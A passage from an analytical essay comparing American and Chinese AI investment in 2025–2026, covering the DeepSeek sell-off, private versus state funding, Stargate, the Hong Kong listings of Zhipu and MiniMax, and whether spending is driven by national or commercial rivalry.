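By the next day, Wall Street analysts were calling the sell-off overdone (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). Nvidia's later sales supported their view. Its revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later, Taboga notes. Cheaper models seem to have increased the demand for chips, because people used AI much more. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026.

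OpenAI cut its prices twice within days of the sell-off and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. A company would respond this way to any cheaper rival, Chinese or American. In March, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. A fund that large probably took more than six weeks to plan, so R1 is unlikely to have been the main reason for it.

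Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has since said that the 380 billion yuan the company promised to spend over three years may be too little, according to CIW's *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs* (2026). DeepSeek, which had made investors think frontier AI might be cheap, has run short of money. Its founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," as reported in Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026).

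### How much each country spends

The most quoted comparison comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which reports that private investment in AI companies in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Press versions of these figures need checking, since *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026) swaps two digits and gives the American figure as $258.9 billion.

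Private investment here means money that outside investors, such as venture capital funds, put into AI companies. It excludes what established companies spend from their own profits, which accounts for most spending on data centres. ByteDance, for example, was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). That is more than five times the private AI investment the index recorded in China for 2025.

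Estimates of company spending show a smaller gap. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives figures for 2025, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) gives forecasts for 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 6 to 1 |
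| Company spending on AI, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | 5 to 1 |
| AI infrastructure and data centres, 2026 (forecast) | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 to 1 |

The last two rows measure different things, so they don't show that the gap is growing. Rhodium expects Chinese spending to double in 2026, which implies it was less than $70 billion in 2025, well below JPMorganChase's figure for that year.

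Chinese companies' own results show that their spending is rising fast. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and Alibaba's spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026). But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $725 billion between them in 2026, or $181 billion each on average. One of these four companies could therefore spend more than Rhodium expects China's entire AI industry to spend.

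Comparing spending in dollars overstates the physical gap between America and China, because data centres cost much less to build in China. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that America will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, while China has over 24. America's total is a little over twice China's, although the count includes older buildings that don't run AI.

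China's share of the world's private AI investment has fallen sharply. It received 48% of global AI equity investment in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and under 4% of private investment in the AI Index for 2025. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain the decline. The decline came after Beijing had made AI a national priority, so a government's ambition is evidently not enough to keep private investors interested.

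### Chinese state money

The AI Index's private totals leave out government-backed funding, which matters much more in China. Central and local governments there run "guidance funds", which invest public money in industries the state wants to develop. The index cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private investment it records for China since 2013.

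Adding this money to China's total narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the funds had spent all $184 billion over ten years, or about $18 billion a year, and kept up that rate in 2025, China's total for that year would be about $31 billion. The American lead would then fall from 23 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Counting American public spending would hardly change this, since Stanford HAI counts only $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

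The word "private" is also misleading in China. Government-led funds supplied 41% of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2023, or 78% including state-owned companies, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*. State ownership can be hard to see. WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies. China Daily reports that Moonshot's newer investors include a Beijing city AI fund and the state-owned China Mobile.

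ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the terms the state attaches to this money now "disproportionately determine what gets built". However, Rhodium expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than on the laboratories that train frontier models. That focus would fit a goal of ending dependence on American suppliers better than a goal of reaching AGI first.

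DeepSeek may become an exception. In May 2026, China's state semiconductor fund was in talks to lead a funding round in which the company hoped to raise more than 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion). That would be a large sum for DeepSeek, but much less than the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single round in 2025.

### Using the race to raise money

The day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate at the White House. They planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029, and OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI. SoftBank is Japanese and MGX is from Abu Dhabi, so American leadership is unlikely to be the main reason either invested.

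The patriotic argument is more useful with governments, which control much of what a data centre needs. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity, nearly a fifth of what all of China's data centres have. Projects of this size need permits and a lot of electricity. According to JPMorganChase, Washington has helped by speeding up energy permits and reducing regulation, and AI companies argue there that export and investment restrictions cost them revenue they need to stay at the frontier.

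The American government may go further and become a shareholder, which would be much like the Chinese approach. In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other laboratories before they sold shares to the public, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026).

Chinese companies can appeal to self-reliance in the same way. Zhipu fits the policy especially well because it has adapted its models to Huawei's chips. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which let the public invest in Chinese rivals to OpenAI.

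Public investors soon had to consider sales as well as the race. The AI Index puts Zhipu's annualized revenue at $53 million and OpenAI's at $25 billion. City News Service reported that by November 2026, Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares had fallen to roughly a tenth of their highs, although Beijing's support for AI had not weakened. Anthropic's shares also fell below their offer price within days of its record-setting IPO, even though it was leading the race.

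### Rivalry between countries or between companies

Companies would have strong reasons to spend heavily on AI even without a rivalry between countries. Google has to keep up with OpenAI, and Tencent with ByteDance. Companies' investments suggest that they think in terms of this commercial competition. Amazon owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. WireScreen found that Tencent has invested in all five of the Chinese start-ups known as the "AI tigers", although it develops competing models itself.

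Chinese companies can also earn back their AI spending through ordinary business. Jefferies analysts say Tencent and Alibaba can use AI to sell more advertising, recommend products better and cut research costs, according to JRJ's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026) ("Chinese cloud companies' capital spending shifts to AI computing"). Chip supply can matter more than beliefs about a race. Rhodium attributes a fall in Tencent's spending during 2025 to difficulty getting AI chips.

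Even investments that look too large for a normal business decision don't show that companies are racing for their countries, because a company that feared losing its customers to a domestic rival might take the same risk. Five big American technology companies had $191 billion left after their investments in 2025, but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, when they raised $163 billion through debt. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together went from a surplus of 170 billion yuan to a deficit of 16 billion.

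National rivalry affects where governments let investors put their money. The founders of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought the company. The Chinese government banned the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the deal. The US government limits American investment in Chinese AI. Neither government stood to make money from these decisions, which kept capital away from Chinese companies.

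The two explanations would be easier to separate in cases where they predict different choices. A company that mainly wanted America to win would build at home even when building abroad was more profitable. But Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Google is spending $6.4 billion in Germany. Supporters of American leadership could reply that this spreads American technology. Researchers could also check whether American companies raise their spending plans after a Chinese breakthrough when their own sales forecasts haven't changed.

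If governments pay extra for national goals, state funds should accept worse returns than private investors in the same industry. The evidence so far doesn't clearly show this. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government funds tend to choose companies that produce less software than those private investors choose, but that the government-backed companies then grow faster.

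A larger American lead would be a good test of whether companies are spending mainly to beat China or to beat each other. If Chinese models fell two years behind, perhaps because distillation had become much harder, companies could slow down only if they had been spending mainly to beat China.
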